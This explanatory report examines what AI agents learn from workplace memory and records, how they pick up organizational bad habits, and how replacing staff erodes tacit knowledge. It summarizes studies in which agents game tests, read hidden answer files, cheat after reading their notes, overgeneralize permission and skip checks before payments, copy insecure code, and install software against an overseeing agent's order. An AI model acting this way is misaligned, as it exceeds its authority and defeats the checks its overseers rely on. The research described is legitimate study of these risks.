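None of these experiments gave the same series of tasks to human newcomers, so they can't show how many months on the job an agent's memory can replace, but they do suggest which part of an experienced employee's knowledge it can. The best results came from recurring cases where somebody supplies the correct answer, and a good deal of office work is like this. Experience also helps people choose well in unfamiliar cases, but AhaBench found little evidence that it does the same for agents.

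An agent's memory has one large advantage over tenure, because a company can copy it. Tablan and colleagues gave each of their models the rules the other had collected. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules, well above the 17.0% it had reached with its own. Sonnet also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4%, using rules from a much weaker model. An experienced nurse can't hand over her system of shortcuts in a minute, and she takes much of it with her when she leaves the hospital. An agent's notes stay with the company, and every agent with access can read them on its first day.

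The notes remain, but no one remembers why they were written. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that agents' own lessons often helped with similar tasks but hurt performance on cases near the edge of where the lesson applied. Broad lessons did more damage than specific ones. For example, an agent that has learned to hold invoicing changes at the end of the month might also hold an urgent fix while wrong invoices go out to customers. A developer who had talked to the accountants would realize they'd want to hear about the problem.

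Lessons also go out of date. If the finance team starts closing the books in the first two days of the month instead, employees will probably hear about it in conversation. The old rule stays in the agent's memory until somebody changes it, and a search may rank it above the new one. The October review cites evidence that models can state that a fact has changed and still answer from the old one.

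Late feedback is probably the hardest problem. By the time the accountants complain on April 1, the agent's memory may already list the March 30 release as a success. To learn from the complaint, the agent needs the original record, some way to match the complaint to it, and a chance to revise the lesson. If the accountants repair the damage without complaining, the wrong lesson stays in the agent's memory.

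### What changing the weights would add

A company could instead train the model further on its experience, so that the knowledge is in the weights. The agent would then not have to find the right note when it needs it. This could help with rules the agent doesn't know to look for, and with habits that are hard to put in a note, such as how bluntly a team writes to its clients. According to the October review, such training may also carry over to cases beyond the ones that prompted it. Similarly, DiSorbo and colleagues found that models trained on people's decisions and their reasons for them improved on unfamiliar scenarios.

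Training knowledge into a model's weights has considerable drawbacks. Tablan and colleagues note that it requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks after every update, and that it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones. Knowledge in weights is also hard to inspect or remove. By contrast, Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out that people can read a playbook and delete wrong or private entries. A company that switches to another developer's model can also keep its notes, but has to repeat the training.

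Training would not solve the feedback problem. If the only feedback on the March 30 release is that the tests passed, training on it would teach the model to release on such days, and the mistake would be harder to find in the model's weights than in a text file. According to the October review, weights are best suited to knowledge that is stable, well tested and frequently used. The month-end rule is better kept as text because the finance team may change it, and someone will then need to edit it the same day.

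## Can agents pick up an organization's bad habits?

An agent that learns local practice well will also learn its flaws. Some bad habits start as deliberate misconduct, but others grow out of decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the second kind, in which people gradually accept departures from a standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

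### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of trouble with its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. From 1981, engineers inspecting used boosters sometimes found that hot gas had eroded a ring, which the design did not allow for.

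Each discovery led to the same steps. Engineers reported a possible danger, NASA formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. People then compared any new damage with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design. They also kept making repairs, such as adding heat-resistant putty. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Challenger then launched in unusually cold weather, a joint failed, and all seven people aboard died.

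This didn't require anyone to break a rule. NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings through official channels, and managers believed that flying was safe if they followed every procedure. *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's accidents, explains that damage to the rings didn't look like a warning because every mission had anomalies on many parts. NASA came to accept foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank in much the same way, until a piece caused the loss of Columbia in 2003.

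The invoicing team could drift like this too. The company requires a second person to approve every change to billing code. Suppose the approver is away, a developer releases a five-line correction without approval, and nothing goes wrong. After that, the team tolerates an unapproved change if it is no more than 20% longer than the last one. If each change is as long as the team tolerates, the tenth after the original will be 5 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 31 lines, about six times the length of the first, although no single increase looked large.

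A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. The space shuttle had returned from all 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. If every flight had carried a one in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

### How newcomers join in

Deliberate misconduct can also become normal. Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe three processes that reinforce one another. A corrupt act becomes part of the routine (institutionalization), people find reasons why it is acceptable (rationalization), and newcomers learn to see it as permissible or even desirable (socialization).

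Newcomers usually wouldn't agree to serious fraud on their first day, but small steps can lead them there. The graduate whose colleagues showed him how to pad his expenses might begin by rounding up a taxi fare. This makes him slightly uncomfortable, and the easiest way to feel better is to decide that everyone does it and the company underpays anyway. He can then use the same excuse to claim for a lunch he never bought. Newcomers can also be drawn in by rewards or while trying to resolve a conflict between two obligations. Anand explains in University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* that in most cases the behavior "creeps up on people" who did not set out to be corrupt.

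An AI agent may have no discomfort to explain away. If so, it wouldn't need the small steps, and a written account of how things are done might be enough to make it join in at once. The records may also contain no better practice to compare with the current one. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company whose employees had treated lying as a normal part of the work since it was founded, so even an agent that read the company's files from the beginning would find no honest period.

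### Copying unsafe code

The strongest evidence that agents copy bad practice comes from software. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues took 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once made a dangerous memory error. They removed the code there and asked agents to write it again from a short description. They used two versions of each project, with and without the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere. They then tested the agents' code with an input known to trigger the original error.

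All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 91% to 42%. In a second experiment, three agents built new web applications next to unrelated ones they did not need to read. When the unrelated applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were correct and secure fell by only 3.4 points on average. Agents seem to copy flaws mostly when they have to rely on the existing code and the flaw fits the task.

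The agents could often find the security flaws in their own code but seldom warned about them unprompted. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review insecure code they had just written for the C and C++ projects, they found the error 64% to 76% of the time. When asked instead to explain the code, their answers cited similar code elsewhere as the pattern they had followed in 75% to 79% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in its final message in 11.8% of insecure solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 never did.

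Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap between the two versions to 39 to 55 points. Telling them to be careful about existing bugs, or to follow good security practice, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. In the web applications, the warning about existing bugs also made agents benefit less from secure neighboring code than when they were told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code, good or bad.

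The study covered a single step, so it doesn't show whether flaws multiply as agents copy one another's work over months. Agents may also read less of the existing code as a project continues. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) reports that they read 83.6% of the relevant code in the first round of a project but only 35.4% by the fifth. Skipping old code prevents agents from copying its flaws, but also means they miss the sound parts.

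There is much less evidence on whether agents copy workarounds recorded in tickets and activity logs, and no experiment seems to have tested this directly. The risk is plausible because software that extracts procedures from such records looks for what people usually do. If 25 of the last 40 invoicing changes went out without a second approval, the extracted procedure may well omit that approval.

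### A shortcut that worked once

An agent with memory can also develop bad habits of its own. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, that ran for 100 rounds and was tested on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behavior was steady until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

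One run with ten test requests can't show how often this happens. In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the past experiences themselves, for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. With these in memory, the models chose what had earned good feedback over what the user or company needed in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with 0% without any memories. The rate fell to 51.4% when the researchers told the models to treat memories as references and decide independently.

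A shortcut can become a habit within a few tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the answer in a hidden file. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often took several games to find and read the file, but after doing so once, they almost always did it again, perhaps partly because they now knew where the file was. Two other models, Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never read it.

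An agent can act correctly and still record a bad lesson for later. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes about this. One wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", which is far more than the user had said. The agents later read their notes before simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a large payment would go. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both rates were below 1%.

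Liang and colleagues also gave agents ten repair jobs in which the code was right and its test was out of date, so changing the test was the proper fix. With its notes from those jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 then cheated on 74% of tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, compared with 29% without notes. Claude Fable 5's cheating rate hardly changed. The experiments loaded the notes every time, whereas a real system might not retrieve a note about old files when an agent is about to make a payment.

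Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that an agent may relearn a bad lesson after it has been deleted. The lesson affects what the agent does, and the record of those actions remains. If the agent later draws lessons from that record, it may arrive at the same mistake again. They found some signs of this, but acknowledge that their data can't show that the earlier lessons caused the later ones.

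Agents succeeded more often when the system kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task, and then discarded that guidance than when it stored the guidance. On a simulated household benchmark, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 54.7% of new tasks with fresh guidance and 26.7% with stored guidance. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rates were much closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%.

### When nobody complains

The invoicing agent might release a change without approval, hear no objection, and treat the silence as permission. People do this too, but the mistake is more understandable in an agent, because its session has often ended before anyone could object. No controlled experiment seems to have isolated this mistake in agents.

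*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (May 2026) is a case report of an agent that treated something much weaker than approval as approval. A research leader was discussing a software tool with the agent and said "continué", which in their conversations usually meant "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and began at once, although a second agent responsible for oversight had told it to stand down. This is a single incident, and the agent was responding to an ambiguous word rather than to silence.

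An agent can also learn to drop a precaution after easy successes. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, gave small models a coding tool for mathematics and deducted points for using it. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained to use the tool, did so on 57.3% of hard problems. After five easy problems that didn't need it, the model used the tool on only 17.2% of the hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.

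### Do agents drift without a push?

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad example, the misleading reward or the tempting shortcut. The experiments show that agents can pick up bad habits, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (October 2026) concludes that existing studies have not established how common drift is when nobody is attacking the agent.

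Whether agents pick up an organization's bad habits is hard to measure. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, as it approached collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated, but they also did so for an agent without memory, because the messages were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. The researchers therefore asked the same test questions after different amounts of harmless history. In this test, memory raised the rate of violations, and more history generally raised it further.

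Bad habits can also become less common over time. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) followed a line of agents that rewrote their own harness, with versions selected by score. Early agents gamed the measure of success in 55% of 38 test cases from a different kind of work, and later ones did so in 39% and then 32%. The score used for selection had never measured this behavior. A version designed by people gamed the measure in 39% of cases.

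### Why slow learners can help an organization

If every agent adopts local practice immediately, the organization may lose a chance to find out what is wrong with it. The classic argument for this comes from a computer simulation. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modeled an organization whose members learn from its "code", meaning its accepted beliefs and ways of working, while the code also learns from them. The simulation works as follows:

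- Reality consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to 1 or −1.
- Each of 50 members starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The code starts with no opinions.
- In each round, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁. A high *p*₁ means fast socialization.
- The code learns only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with it about a fact, it adopts their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*, where *k* is the number in this group who disagree minus the number who agree.

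Eventually the members and the code agree about everything, whether or not they are right, and learning stops. March found that the organization generally ends up knowing more when members learn slowly, especially if the code learns fast.

A single disagreement shows why. Suppose just one member knows more than the code and is right about a fact that the code has wrong, so *k* is 1. Ignoring everything else that might change, the chance that the code learns from this member before the member gives in is

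*p*₂ ÷ (1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂))

If *p*₂ is 0.1 and the member learns slowly, with *p*₁ also at 0.1, this chance is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%. If *p*₁ is 0.9, it is about 11%. If the member always conforms at once, the code has one round to learn, and the chance is 10%.

This disadvantages slow learners, because fast learners get more of the benefit. Staff turnover can have a similar effect. When members learn fast, replacing some of them in each round improves the organization's knowledge, up to a point. The recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but they know different things.

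Agents seem to be very fast learners. They tend to follow context files even when these are out of date, and agents in Sun and colleagues' study copied errors they could recognize. Adding agents or starting new sessions wouldn't necessarily bring more variety, since copies of one model start with much the same beliefs and new sessions may all begin by reading the same file.

The simulation leaves out some things that favor fast learning. For a date format or a folder name, consistency matters more than choosing the best option. March's simulated members also hold only one belief about each fact, so they lose their own when they adopt the one in the code. But an agent can follow a convention and still report that it looks wrong, especially if instructed to in its context file.

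### Telling a good exception from a bad one

A newcomer's ignorance can be useful, because someone who isn't used to seeing the invoicing team skip an approval is more likely to ask why it does. A company can create such a newcomer at any time by having a copy of the agent review the team's work with the company's written rules but none of the team's notes. This reviewer would also object to sound habits. It would probably ask why a finished correction is waiting until the 1st, just as a new mechanic might object to an unofficial method that works better than the manual.

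To sort these objections, the team needs to know why each exception exists and who is responsible for it. The table compares two of the team's habits, assuming company policy is to release corrections as soon as they pass their tests.

| Question | Holding changes at month end | Releasing without a second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule does it depart from? | Release corrections promptly | A second person approves billing changes |
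| What was the reason? | The accountants are closing the books | The approver was away one day |
| Does the reason still hold? | Yes, every month | No |
| Who owns the exception? | The finance team | Nobody |
| How far does it extend? | The last two days, unless finance agrees | Nobody set a limit |
| What should the agent do? | Follow it | Get approval and report the habit |

Writing exceptions down is not enough, since NASA formally recorded its waivers. A useful entry would state the original standard, so that people compare the next case with that standard rather than with the last exception. It would set an expiry date, after which the owner has to justify the exception again, and specify what result would end the exception early. For the O-rings, that result could have been any erosion deeper than on the first flight where it appeared.

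No experiment seems to have tested whether records like these stop agents from spreading bad exceptions. In the closest evidence, Liang and colleagues had 599 of the agents' notes about permissions rated, and 93% were broader than what the user had said. It would therefore be safer for the owner to write the entry than to leave it to the agent. Agents can also make mistakes when the record is accurate. Those that read the original conversation instead of a note still acted without a necessary check in 10% to 60% of runs. An exception that weakens a safeguard therefore also needs a limit in the software, such as a release system that accepts an unapproved billing change only while the owner's exception is in force.

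## What happens to human tacit knowledge when agents replace experienced staff?

Agents learn local practice from people by reading their notes, asking them questions or studying records of their work. A company that replaces those people with agents can lose that knowledge. Experienced staff take it with them, juniors no longer get the tasks that would have taught it to them, and the people who stay get less practice.

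### When experienced staff leave

Researchers call an organization's loss of know-how organizational forgetting. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) studied it in 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, using a year and a half of weekly data. Unit costs fell as the stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind these savings faded rapidly.

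Studies of forgetting often use an equation like this one:

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + new experience

Here λ is the share of knowledge that survives from one month to the next. In 1990 Linda Argote and two colleagues estimated it at about 0.75 for the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships would keep 0.75¹² ≈ 3% of its knowledge after a year. The economist Peter Thompson re-examined the shipyards in 2007 and estimated a loss of about 4% to 6% a month, so a yard would keep roughly half or more after a year. Both estimates are based on the yards' productivity, so they don't show how much knowledge left with particular workers.

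When a company hands its invoicing to an agent, its employees gain almost no new experience of that work, and how long they could still take it back depends on how quickly they forget what they know. Interviewing people before they leave saves some of their knowledge, but the experts consulted for XCON, a program that configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, left out a great deal until they saw the program make a mistake.

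Some companies have reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It withdrew the cuts the next month and admitted it had been wrong to consider the jobs unnecessary. The employees' union said calls had been increasing.

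Neither company blamed a loss of local knowledge. The bank seems to have misjudged how much work there was, and it changed its mind within weeks, before anyone had time to forget much. If a company waits two years, its former employees may have other jobs, and the people it hires instead will also lack local knowledge.

### When juniors lose their tasks

A new tool can deprive junior staff of practice without replacing any senior staff. In *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) compared traditional and robotic surgery over two years at five sites and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 leading teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs assistance, so trainees help from the start and do more as they improve. In robotic surgery, one surgeon can control the instruments from a console, so trainees can do little but watch. Beane estimates that trainees get "ten to twenty times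 less practice" (quoted by UC Santa Barbara).

A few trainees became competent anyway. They specialized earlier than they were supposed to, rehearsed away from the operating room, and took on operations with less supervision than the rules called for. Hospitals could therefore still point to some well-trained robotic surgeons, although the official training no longer worked for most trainees.

Juniors in many professions fund their training by doing routine work. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that an employer has little reason to pay for general training if a rival can then hire the person it trained. The income from routine work helps solve this problem. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses that income but still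 has to train the associate.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, they assume that the junior has no money to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. The senior therefore wants to stretch out the training to get as much work as possible in return. AI makes basic work less valuable, but it may also make a fully trained person more productive. The outcome depends on this ratio:

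expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below *e*, the senior has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could end it.

Suppose AI alone does legal work worth $100 an hour, and a trained lawyer using AI does work worth $400. A novice who barely outperforms AI also produces about $100, so the trained lawyer produces about four times as much as the novice, and the firm will keep training novices. If AI improves until it produces $200 alone and the trained lawyer produces $450, the lawyer produces only about 2.25 times as much as a novice. The lawyer is more productive than before, but the firm may no longer find it worthwhile to train new ones.

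Becker's problem affects local knowledge less, because a rival has little use for someone who knows when this company's accountants close their books. But juniors usually learn local knowledge while doing the same routine work that teaches them general skills, so if the firm stops hiring them for that work, they learn neither.

### How automation could lower later output

Juniors may learn less even if they all keep their jobs. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines do some of the routine tasks and novices do the rest. An expert needs more than one novice, so there are not enough novices for everyone, and the least skilled experts go without. The best experts pass their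 skill on to several people each, which makes the next generation more skilled. In the long run, output grows each period by a factor of

*n*^θ

where *n* is the number of novices per working expert and θ is higher when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

When machines take over more of the routine tasks, output rises immediately because the machines do those tasks better. The best experts also need fewer novices, so some novices go to weaker experts, who can now start producing. This raises output further at first. But those novices learn less than they would have from the best experts, so they later have less to teach.

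In Ide's numerical example, *n* falls from 1.7 to 1.2 and θ is 0.5, so growth per period falls from about 30% to about 10%. Ide's discount rate suggests that each period lasts about ten years. The table compares output with what it would have been without the new automation.

| Periods after the change | Difference in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | About the same |
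| 4 | −16% |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. In the model, automation lowers later output when it leaves fewer novices working with the best experts. It can raise later output if it also saves experts enough supervision time to take on more projects. In this example, the best experts would have to run over 42% more projects (1.7 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.42) to train more novices than before.

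Experts don't prevent the loss because a novice can't pay them for the future value of what they teach. Ide's main assumption, that novices learn from the people they work beside, has some support. He cites research at a large company where younger engineers received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues. But there is little evidence yet about where juniors go when AI takes over their tasks. Ide's basic model also unrealistically assumes that a novice becomes a copy of one mentor, though he relaxes this assumption in extensions.

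### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used the best-known data on entry-level work, from the payroll company ADP, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

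Employment of young people fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or were let go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Young workers lost ground in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. This suggests that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn at work. If so, companies are still paying for tacit knowledge but hiring fewer of the people who would later acquire it.

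Researchers disagree about whether AI caused the gap. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and closely followed interest rates. LinkedIn profiles also showed that people who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and this difference appeared before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They accept that some differences predate ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

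Public data suggests that the pattern isn't new. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares young workers in exposed industries with older workers and with other industries. By the end of 2025, the young workers' relative employment had fallen by about 16%, compared with about 15% and 18% by the same calculation for the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions. Older workers in these industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, but this time their employment seems to have held up.

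Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take another job.

It is fairly well documented that fewer people are entering jobs exposed to AI, but how much of the decline AI caused is still uncertain. If high interest rates were the main cause, companies may start hiring juniors again when borrowing gets cheaper, but they would still have a gap of several years in which few people learned the work.

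### Getting out of practice

Experienced people may also lose skills while AI helps them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

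The doctors were experienced, so a lack of initial training doesn't explain the fall. But the study had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI, so another change at the same time, such as in the patients or the workload, may explain it. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence about learning something new. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

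The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to work out how to fix them.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it only about concepts, or asked it to explain the code it wrote, averaged 65% to 86%, compared with 24% to 39% for those who handed over the coding or relied on it to fix their errors. These groups had only two to seven members each, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have learned more. The experiment lasted about an hour and used an old model in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, which require even less from the person,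 but did not test them.

### Who would notice the mistake?

Once people stop doing a kind of work, they have less to write down about it, and an agent has no one to watch or ask. Suppose the company with the invoicing code also has an agent close the books, and the accountants leave. The invoicing agent still releases no changes in the last two days of the month. The new agent may finish in an hour, making that rule unnecessary, or a change released during that hour might corrupt the accounts. The accountants could have said which in a minute. Now somebody has to work it out from the records or run a test.

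Fewer people can also spot an agent's errors, which could cancel out improvements in the agent itself. Suppose an agent makes mistakes on 50 of every 1,000 invoices, and experienced staff catch 80% of them. Ten mistakes reach customers. A better agent makes only 20 mistakes, but by then the reviewers have never prepared an invoice themselves and catch 30%. Now 14 mistakes reach customers:

mistakes that reach customers = mistakes made × (1 − share caught)

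The company might not notice the change, because the number of mistakes its reviewers report would have fallen from 40 to 6. It could check by slipping a few known errors into the invoices and counting how many the reviewers find.

### What AI can preserve

AI can also spread expertise that would otherwise stay with a few people. The customer support assistant described earlier helped new workers catch up months sooner, and an agent's notes stay with the company when people leave.

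But that assistant drew heavily on the chats of top performers. If the company let those people go, it would still have their answers to old questions but nobody to work out good answers for the next product, so stored expertise is most useful where the work changes slowly.

Some skills are not worth preserving. Few companies need an employee who can add up a ledger by hand, and none of the studies above shows that losing such a skill does harm. A skill is worth practicing if someone might need it to take over from the agent, judge its work, or teach it something new. For example, a company could have a junior accountant close the books for one small subsidiary each month, with a senior colleague available for questions, and compare the result with the agent's only afterward. The junior would get real practice, and any difference between the two results would give the senior accountant a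 reason to check both for mistakes.
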